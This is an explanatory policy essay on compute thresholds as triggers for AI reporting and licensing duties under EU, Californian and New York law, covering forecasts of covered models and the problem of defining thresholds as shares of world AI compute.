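# Compute thresholds for AI reporting and licensing, and the problem of measuring shares of world compute

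## How computing power triggers legal duties

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power set by law. A company that uses more than that amount to build an artificial intelligence model must notify an authority, publish safety documents or report serious accidents. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first working example came in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union, California and New York have since put thresholds into statute. These laws target general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They are the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few companies can afford to build them at the largest scale.

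Developers train these models by running data through them and adjusting their parameters, a very large set of numbers, step by step until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, which anyone with the right records can count. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* why this count appeals to regulators. Models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or when they fail. A developer can estimate the count before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

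The same researchers call training compute a crude proxy for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When users reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of harmful candidates in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. A threshold high enough to exempt small firms will also miss specialised models of this kind.

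The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law are absolute numbers. A less familiar design would set the threshold as a share of the world's AI computing power. This would require measuring the world total in addition to what current laws already require companies to measure.

### Operations and operations per second

"Compute" can mean either an amount of work or a capacity. As an amount of work, it is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each operation is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the number format that most AI training uses. As a capacity, it is the number of operations that a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of work to the distance a car has travelled, which makes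 capacity the car's speed. The amount of work done depends on both capacity and running time, so even a slow chip can do any amount of work given enough years.

Four quantities connect the two:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × training time (seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below one because the chips wait for data and for each other, and faults interrupt long runs.

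Heim and Koessler give the simplest case. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. One A100 running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. For a more realistic run, suppose a developer has 10,000 of these chips, keeps them busy for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and gets 40 per cent of their peak speed:

10,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

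That falls just short of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law. The run would cross it with three more days of training, or with 42 per cent utilisation instead of 40 over the original 90 days. The developer would need about 103,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Californian and New York law, in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can therefore estimate the total closely, but may still put a borderline run on the wrong side of a threshold because usually only the developer knows the utilisation.

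Heim and Koessler do not think this imprecision matters much. When they wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a measurement error of a few per cent would rarely decide whether a leading model fell under the rules. Frontier companies' models soon exceed any given threshold by a wide margin, but the error could still decide whether the rules cover a model very close to the threshold.

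Legislators also have to decide which computation counts. An explanatory recital to the EU's AI Act counts initial training ("pre-training"), the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. California and New York count the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. In the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, fine-tuning added about 14 per cent. In the example above, an extra 1 per cent would leave the total below the EU line, but an extra 14 per cent would lift it to 1.1 × 10^25, over the line. Their argument also depends on fine-tuning continuing to use much less compute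 than pre-training, as it did in 2024, and that could change.

A legislature can set a threshold in total operations or in operations per second. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, used both. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the copy of the bill in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "computing cluster" as a set of connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A "covered model", at least until 2027, could be one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The smallest such cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A rule in operations applies to someone who trains a model, but a rule in operations per second applies to anyone who holds the machines,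 whether they train new models on them, serve existing ones to customers or leave them idle.

A share of world compute usually means a share of capacity, which is hard to add up because chips differ in speed. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Suppose a company owns 20,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, each with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed. Its stock is 20,000 + (2.5 × 40,000) = 120,000 H100e. The ratio depends on the number format, because a chip that can work with shorter numbers often processes them faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, uses 8-bit speeds where the chip supports them. An analyst who used 16-bit speeds instead could get a different total for the same chips.

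### Reporting and licensing

Crossing a compute threshold can trigger two kinds of legal duty. Under a reporting obligation, the company must tell a regulator what it is doing but can carry on without waiting for approval. A licensing obligation requires the company to get permission before training or releasing its model.

Reporting and licensing rules will both sometimes misclassify a company. Under a reporting rule, the damage is modest and mostly reversible. A company covered by mistake wastes staff time on an unnecessary report. If the rule misses a company, the regulator can still ask for the information later.

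Under a licensing rule, both errors have serious consequences. A company that needs a permit only because someone overestimated its compute must leave its machines idle while it waits. For the cluster in the example above, a month of waiting forgoes about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the whole run, while the owner still pays for the chips. A company mistakenly placed below the threshold trains and releases a model without the examination the licence requires. If it has published the model's parameters, a later ruling cannot recall them. A company that miscounts in good faith also risks having broken the law from the first day of training, whereas under a reporting rule it would have filed a form late.

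This is why Heim and Koessler want compute to work as a first filter. High compute would trigger notification and closer study, and the results, such as tests of what the model can do, would determine which safety measures the developer must take. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A licensing system could work the same way, using compute to determine who must apply and tests to determine who gets a permit. Applicants would still have to wait, though, and that delay makes a wrong classification harmful. A threshold set as a share of world compute is more exposed to this problem than a fixed number, because the regulator can mismeasure either the company's compute or the world's.

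### The triggers in current law

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments and keeps the figure of 10^25. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act into its present form. Illinois has adopted a fourth law, SB 315, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press article of November 2026, describes as similar to the California and New York laws.

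| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue test | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | None for basic duties; over $500 million a year for the rest | All: transparency report on release, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: public safety framework, risk summaries to the state | 1 January 2026 |
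| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | None for basic duties; over $500 million a year for the rest | All: transparency report on release, incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: public safety framework, risk summaries, registration with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No figure in The Paypers | No figure in The Paypers | Similar to California's, with independent compliance audits | Start of 2027 |

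The Illinois row is based on that press account, not the statute, so a developer could not use it to decide whether the law applies.

European law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk, one whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission can also decide to place a model with less compute in that class, with or without an alert from its scientific panel. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's indicative criteria for a general-purpose model are 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission accepts that some models below this lower threshold may qualify and some above it may not.

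California and New York define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model ("foundation model") trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one. A developer who has begun training and intends to use that much compute also qualifies, so duties can exist before training reaches the threshold.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and carry most of the duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they must send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months by default. A new company with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and owe only the basic duties. It would also face little risk of punishment in New York, because the civil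 penalties in the main enforcement section, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to failures by large developers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists the transparency report and incident reporting as duties of frontier developers generally, so The Paypers' description of the New York law as applying only to companies above the revenue threshold is too narrow.

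The close match between the two state laws is recent. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the amendments aligned the Act with California's law. They also moved the start date from the ninetieth day after enactment to 1 January 2027, according to the Assembly's version of the amending bill, *A. 9449* (New York State Senate).

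All three texts provide for revision. The Commission must amend the EU figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. New York's regulator will recommend changes in an annual report from 2028. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, first by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. SB 53 also requires the department to weigh whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A fixed number of operations meets all three criteria reasonably well. A share of world compute is at a disadvantage because no developer can calculate its share from its own records.

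The US federal government has moved against state AI rules without replacing them. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) discusses the New York law alongside an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed against state AI laws. New York amended its Act three months after the order but did not repeal it. In November 2026, The Paypers still described the rules for large developers as overlapping state regimes and named no federal statute. If the federal government adopts an equivalent rule on incident reporting, regulators in California and New York may accept compliance with it in place of their own state's rule.

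### Registration in New York and proposals for licences

Developers above the EU and Californian thresholds must do more than report, but they do not need a license to train or release a model. The EU requires them to reduce systemic risks, and California requires the large ones to follow their own safety frameworks. The audits in Illinois, as The Paypers describes them, check compliance and do not grant permission.

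New York comes closest to licensing, but its system is compulsory registration. Under section 1428 of the RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the company must renew it every two years or when something material changes. The section sets no safety test for the filing and does not provide for the regulator to approve or refuse it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, a trivial sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. An error about who must register would be easy to correct. However, a later legislature could readily add an approval step to the prohibition.

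Licensing above a compute threshold exists only in proposals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two from the United States. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks, under which models above a compute threshold would require notice of development, an evaluation and a licence before deployment, but no licence before training. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would go further and divide models into tiers. Developers of lower-compute models would register in advance and run benchmark tests, while those with higher-compute models would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment.

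How much uncertainty a regulator can tolerate depends on whether the permit is required before training or before deployment. A developer seeking a permit to deploy has finished the training run and can count the operations it used, but one seeking a permit to train can only forecast them. That forecast depends on the utilisation figure, which also determined whether the 90-day example crossed the EU threshold. Some proposals add a still higher threshold above which nobody could develop or deploy a model, with exceptions for work such as a multinational safety consortium or for models with strong evidence of safety.

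## Why the reach of a fixed threshold changes

Few developers had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP when the European Union settled on that threshold in 2023. Epoch AI's data on notable models show four released above it by the end of that year, 24 by the end of 2024 and 33 by the middle of 2025. The threshold stayed the same while the compute used to train frontier language models grew, by Epoch AI's estimate, about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in two years will be 25 times the size of today's largest. Over time, other developers can afford runs that only the leaders could afford before, partly because the supply of chips is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of newly sold AI computing capacity at nine months.

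### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with the total compute that the world would use for AI. Records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 implied that this total would grow 6.3 times a year, while a 2024 forecast by Dean gave 3.4 times. They averaged the two rates to get 4.1 times a year, giving Dean's three times the weight of the other, a choice they describe as subjective.

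They then assigned 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The remainder covers experiments, serving customers and other uses. They divided the training compute among models using a pattern in the historical data. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90 per cent of all training compute, and models trained with between a hundredth and a tenth as much used 8.6 per cent. The split was similar in earlier years.

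The method also needs the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning assumed would be between 5 and 50 per cent of a year's training compute, roughly the range in past data. Their simulation filled each size band with models until the band's compute ran out, and they ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

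| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of results are running totals, which exaggerate the contrast with the last column. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models a regulator has to handle each year would slightly more than double over those three years, while the running total would nearly quadruple. Which figure matters more depends on how long developers keep old models on the market.

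Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but the evidence is weaker because they had drawn the model's inputs from the same years. They estimated that 23 models would be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, very close to the recorded 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

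Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method, which started from investment in the largest training run and estimated the rest from there. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, against Kumar and Manning's median of 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure would fall to 61 if investment stalled and rise to 528 if AI proved very profitable and many companies joined in. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which leaves out many smaller models, so they are more likely to undercount as a threshold falls further behind the frontier.

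A law may apply to more or fewer models than these counts include. Kumar and Manning point out that European rules would not reach a model available only in China, and might not reach image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model could acquire duties too. The number of companies also grows more slowly than the number of models, since one developer may release several models a year.

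### The latest counts

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models from 12 developers. That total is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so their forecast was on course at that point. Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The list is too old to test the forecast for the end of 2026, which is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

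Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure but infers from the model's performance and the developer's resources that training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

Where a developer disclosed too little for a direct calculation, the researchers often estimated training compute from test scores. They fitted a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then read off the compute that matched the other model's scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated this way at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the EU threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is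 probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the Californian threshold.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined what they call a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute must meet extra reporting or transparency requirements. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

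They forecast 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals that span 6 to 35 across those years. A narrower band, reaching down to about a third of the largest run, would contain 6 to 8 a year. Such stable numbers would let a regulator plan its staffing years ahead, which it cannot easily do with a fixed threshold.

The flat trend follows largely from how the method works. Call the year's training compute T and the largest run's share of it s, so that the largest run uses s × T. Models within a factor of ten of it receive about 0.9 × T between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.39 times the size of the largest. The number of models is then:

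(0.9 × T) ÷ (0.39 × s × T) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

Total compute cancels out, so the number of models depends only on the share s, however much compute grows. The midpoint of Kumar and Manning's assumed range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.16, which gives 15 models. A share of 0.05 would give 46, and a share of 0.5 would give 5. They used the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their forecast stays level.

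Past counts were less steady. In 2020, the dataset contains 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest, followed by 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. Epoch AI found only a weak historical trend in a similar count, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56. A frontier-connected threshold prevents the number of models covered from growing just because everyone's training runs get larger, but that number still changes with how many companies compete near the top.

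A single release can also move the cut-off sharply. At the end of 2024, the largest run in Epoch AI's data was still Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a factor-of-ten rule would have started 2025 with a cut-off of 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only six, including Grok-3, reach that level. A developer that trained a model with the same compute as OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, in the following quarter would have had no obligations under the rule, even though Kumar and Manning record GPT-4o as the largest model released in 2024.

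Whether that outcome is acceptable depends on where the danger comes from. If a model is risky because of what it can do, it remains risky after a competitor trains a bigger one. If the main concern is new capabilities that nobody has studied, a rule that follows the frontier covers the right models. Kumar and Manning leave this question open.

The rule also requires someone to know the size of the largest run. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If frontier compute had continued to grow fivefold a year, the true largest run would by then have been around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator relying on public estimates would have set its cut-off at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the correct level, and covered many models the rule was meant to exempt. Developers would have the same problem, because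 they would need a figure that a competitor may regard as a trade secret.

### A relative threshold in use

Epoch AI applied a rule of this kind to hardware when choosing the machines for its GPU Clusters dataset. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) According to its documentation, a cluster built between 2017 and 2024 qualifies if, on the day it began operating, its theoretical peak performance was at least 1 per cent of the largest known cluster's. Epoch AI chose a moving cut-off because hardware improves quickly and because, to match the state of the art, developers usually need more compute than earlier models used.

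*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the dataset, covered systems into 2025 and measured each one as a percentage of the leading system of its time. For systems after 2024, the dataset's documentation now replaces that percentage with a fixed minimum equivalent to 1,000 H100s, which was 1 per cent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024.

That number soon fell below 1 per cent of the leading cluster. A leading cluster of 200,000 H100e would have raised a 1 per cent cut-off to 2,000. By September 2026 the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and 1 per cent of that is 7,000. The fixed minimum is one-seventh of that. For a research dataset, this means a longer list of clusters to investigate. A regulator that fixed its threshold in the same way would gradually extend legal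 duties to smaller operators.

While the cut-off moved, it depended on public information about the leading cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs that Epoch AI had recorded. An undisclosed cluster larger than the known leader would have made the cut-off too low. The researchers could correct this later by recalculating the cut-off and removing entries, but a regulator would already have imposed duties based on it.

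### Better algorithms and the case for lowering the number

The growing number of models is an argument for raising a fixed threshold, but algorithmic progress is an argument for lowering it. When researchers find better training methods or prepare better data, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, and a model that lawmakers had meant to cover with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be far below it.

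Epoch AI tested its estimation method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold. The model's test scores were typical of one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times its compute. The Qwen gap is within the method's usual error, so it is weak evidence about that model, but it does show that two models on opposite sides of the threshold can have much the same abilities.

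LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model can approach the larger one's performance with much less training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, has helped produce "reasoning" models that do extra computation when they answer a question. This computation happens after training, so it is not counted in the training total. For the same reason, Epoch AI would not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1.

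Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it exempts more models with capabilities that once justified regulation. If the threshold is lowered to cover those models, the regulator must also handle many ordinary ones. Tying the threshold to the largest training run does not resolve this conflict, because the threshold then rises even as smaller, more efficient runs produce more capable models.

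### Legal powers to change the number

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computation brings more developers above it and so strengthens the case for raising it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, which would make the rules less dependent on the threshold.

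Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the provision as a statutory duty to update the threshold. It adds that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can therefore exempt an unusual model without changing the threshold, but it must consider each case separately, which would be slow if dozens of developers applied.

Governments began asking for a change before the duties took effect. In January 2025, Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government wanted the threshold updated by 2 August 2025. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany both favoured a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to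 brief member states on it that September.

In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published an external study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They proposed regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold. Developers would know when the threshold might change, and reviewers could use their judgment about algorithms, which a formula based only on the largest training run cannot take into account.

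The Commission made little visible progress on the compute threshold in the first half of 2026. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and ranked work on the wider systemic-risk criteria lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. Lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act that summer but did not change the threshold.

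California and New York have slower procedures for changing their thresholds. Their annual reviews produce only recommendations, and legislators in each state would have to amend the statute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from 7 at the end of 2025 to 47 by the time of New York's first review in 2028.

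## A threshold set as a share of the world's AI compute

A fixed threshold and a fraction of the largest training run both apply to individual models. A share of world compute applies to whoever holds the chips, and compares that holder with everyone else. The formula is a ratio:

s = c ÷ C

The share s is c/C, where c is the compute of one company, country or site and C is the world total. Both amounts must be in the same unit and for the same date. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, legal duties would begin once s exceeded 0.01.

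### One per cent in chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and 1 per cent of that is 200,000 H100e. Some of those chips were not yet running. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, roughly 16 million H100e were in use, and 1 per cent of those is 160,000. A company running 180,000 H100e would hold 0.9 per cent of the chips sold but 1.1 per cent of the chips in operation, so legislators would have to specify in the statute which total applies.

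An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, the settings used earlier for the A100, 200,000 of them would perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The same arithmetic gives the holding that a developer needs for smaller runs:

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 0.016% |
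| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 160,000 | 0.8% |

A threshold of 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would have been slightly above the share a developer needed to hold for the largest known training run. Many developers could exceed the existing statutory thresholds while holding far less than 1 per cent.

### What a law could count

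Suppose a cloud company, Northmere, owns 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including 60,000 it bought that year. It rents 220,000 to an AI developer that owns no chips and runs the other 80,000 for its own products. Its largest site has 120,000. All the chip owners in its home country, including Northmere, hold 700,000 in total.

One of the possible rules also depends on the world total of chips sold in 2025 alone. Epoch AI reports that newly sold capacity doubles every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, 2025 would account for 60 per cent of all capacity ever sold, or about 12 million H100e, which is accurate enough for an example.

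| What the law counts | Amount (H100e) | World total (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Northmere owns | 300,000 | 20 million | 1.5% |
| Chips Northmere uses itself | 80,000 | 20 million | 0.4% |
| Chips Northmere bought in 2025 | 60,000 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| Chips at its largest site | 120,000 | 20 million | 0.6% |
| Chips in its home country | 700,000 | 20 million | 3.5% |

A 1 per cent threshold puts duties on Northmere if the law counts chips owned, but on its tenant, which uses 1.1 per cent of the world's AI compute, if the law counts chips used. The tenant is also the company that might be training a dangerous model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a rule based on ownership could miss two of the leading developers.

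Counting a year's new chips would identify companies that are expanding. A newcomer that bought its first 150,000 H100e in 2025 would have 1.25 per cent of that year's sales but only 0.75 per cent of the stock. If an established owner stopped buying, its share of sales would fall to zero even though it kept all its machines.

Single sites are the easiest to observe from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, or 0.05 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. But a company could stay below a site threshold by spreading its chips across several buildings, as Northmere does.

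National shares are better suited to treaties and trade controls than to setting a developer's duties, because those duties would depend on how much compute others in the same country bought. A threshold based on national shares would also leave much of the world uncovered. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a global comparison in which all of Africa controls less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

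### Existing laws and proposals

No known law or published proposal uses a share of world compute to trigger a developer's duties, though a bill introduced in late 2026 might.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. The four that specify thresholds all use absolute amounts. They would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two also limit operations per second, and one would monitor any holding above 16 H100s. These limits are stricter than a 1 per cent share. Sixteen H100s were 0.00008 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, and the highest speed limit, 10^20 operations per second, equals about 100,000 H100s, or 0.5 per cent.

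The idea closest to such a threshold comes from competition policy. *LLM Harms* reports that antitrust scholars have argued for "compute quotas" modelled on spectrum caps, which limit how much of the radio spectrum one telecoms company may hold. A legislature could set such a quota as a share of the world's AI compute. The quota would be meant to prevent monopoly, so it would limit how much compute a company may own but would not require reports on its models.

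### The argument for a share

Without a published proposal to draw on, the argument for a share threshold has to borrow from defences of other compute thresholds. It needs four premises:

1. Building the most capable models takes a large holding of chips.
2. The gravest new risks appear first in those models.
3. Few entities hold that many chips.
4. A regulator can measure the share.

If all four are true, a share threshold directs scrutiny to the companies where new dangers are most likely to emerge and exempts everyone else.

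There is good evidence that developers need a large holding of chips to compete at the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes scaling laws in which a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, although its practical abilities improve less evenly. A developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Ten thousand H100s, 0.05 per cent of the 2025 stock, would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, that developer would finish well behind the leaders.

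The premise is weaker for any particular level of ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each extra unit of compute brings less improvement. Very large AI models therefore lose their relative advantage over time, and developers with little money or hardware eventually get access to frontier abilities. New training methods could change this result, but if it holds, a large share of the world's compute will matter less each year.

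Small holders can also discover methods that reduce the compute needed for training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances in algorithms and found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. This does not refute the premise, because discovering a method takes much less compute than training a frontier model with it. But restrictions on large holders would leave much of the research that lowers compute requirements unaffected.

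Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that new risks appear first in the largest models. Its evidence is that, up to then, frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If a future model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, the essay argues, the first one to do so will probably have been trained with an unprecedented amount of compute.

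Sudden gains in ability would strengthen this argument. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until the model gets whole answers right. Anderljung and others reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a regulator that saw only the final scores would have had little warning of the jump.

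The main counterexample is OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of its reasoning model o1, released alongside o1 in September 2024. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

A share threshold handles this problem better than a training threshold does because it counts the chips used for reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and answering users, as well as those used for initial training. A developer with a large enough total would have duties covering its small models too. This advantage depends on counting all the chips a developer uses, rather than only those it owns, because OpenAI, for example, rents most of its hardware.

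Few entities hold more than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, partly because the shares add up to 100 per cent, which leaves room for at most 99 such owners. That limit would hold however fast the industry grew, whereas the number of models above a fixed threshold has no such limit. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The other 29 per cent could include at most 28 more owners with over 1 per cent each.

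This guarantee weakens as the cut-off falls. To include every owner with enough H100s to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, the law would need a cut-off of about 0.16 per cent, which as many as 620 owners could meet. The real number would be much lower because the largest companies hold so much of the world's compute. Even so, legislators would have to choose between a short list and one that includes every developer able to cross California's current threshold within 90 days.

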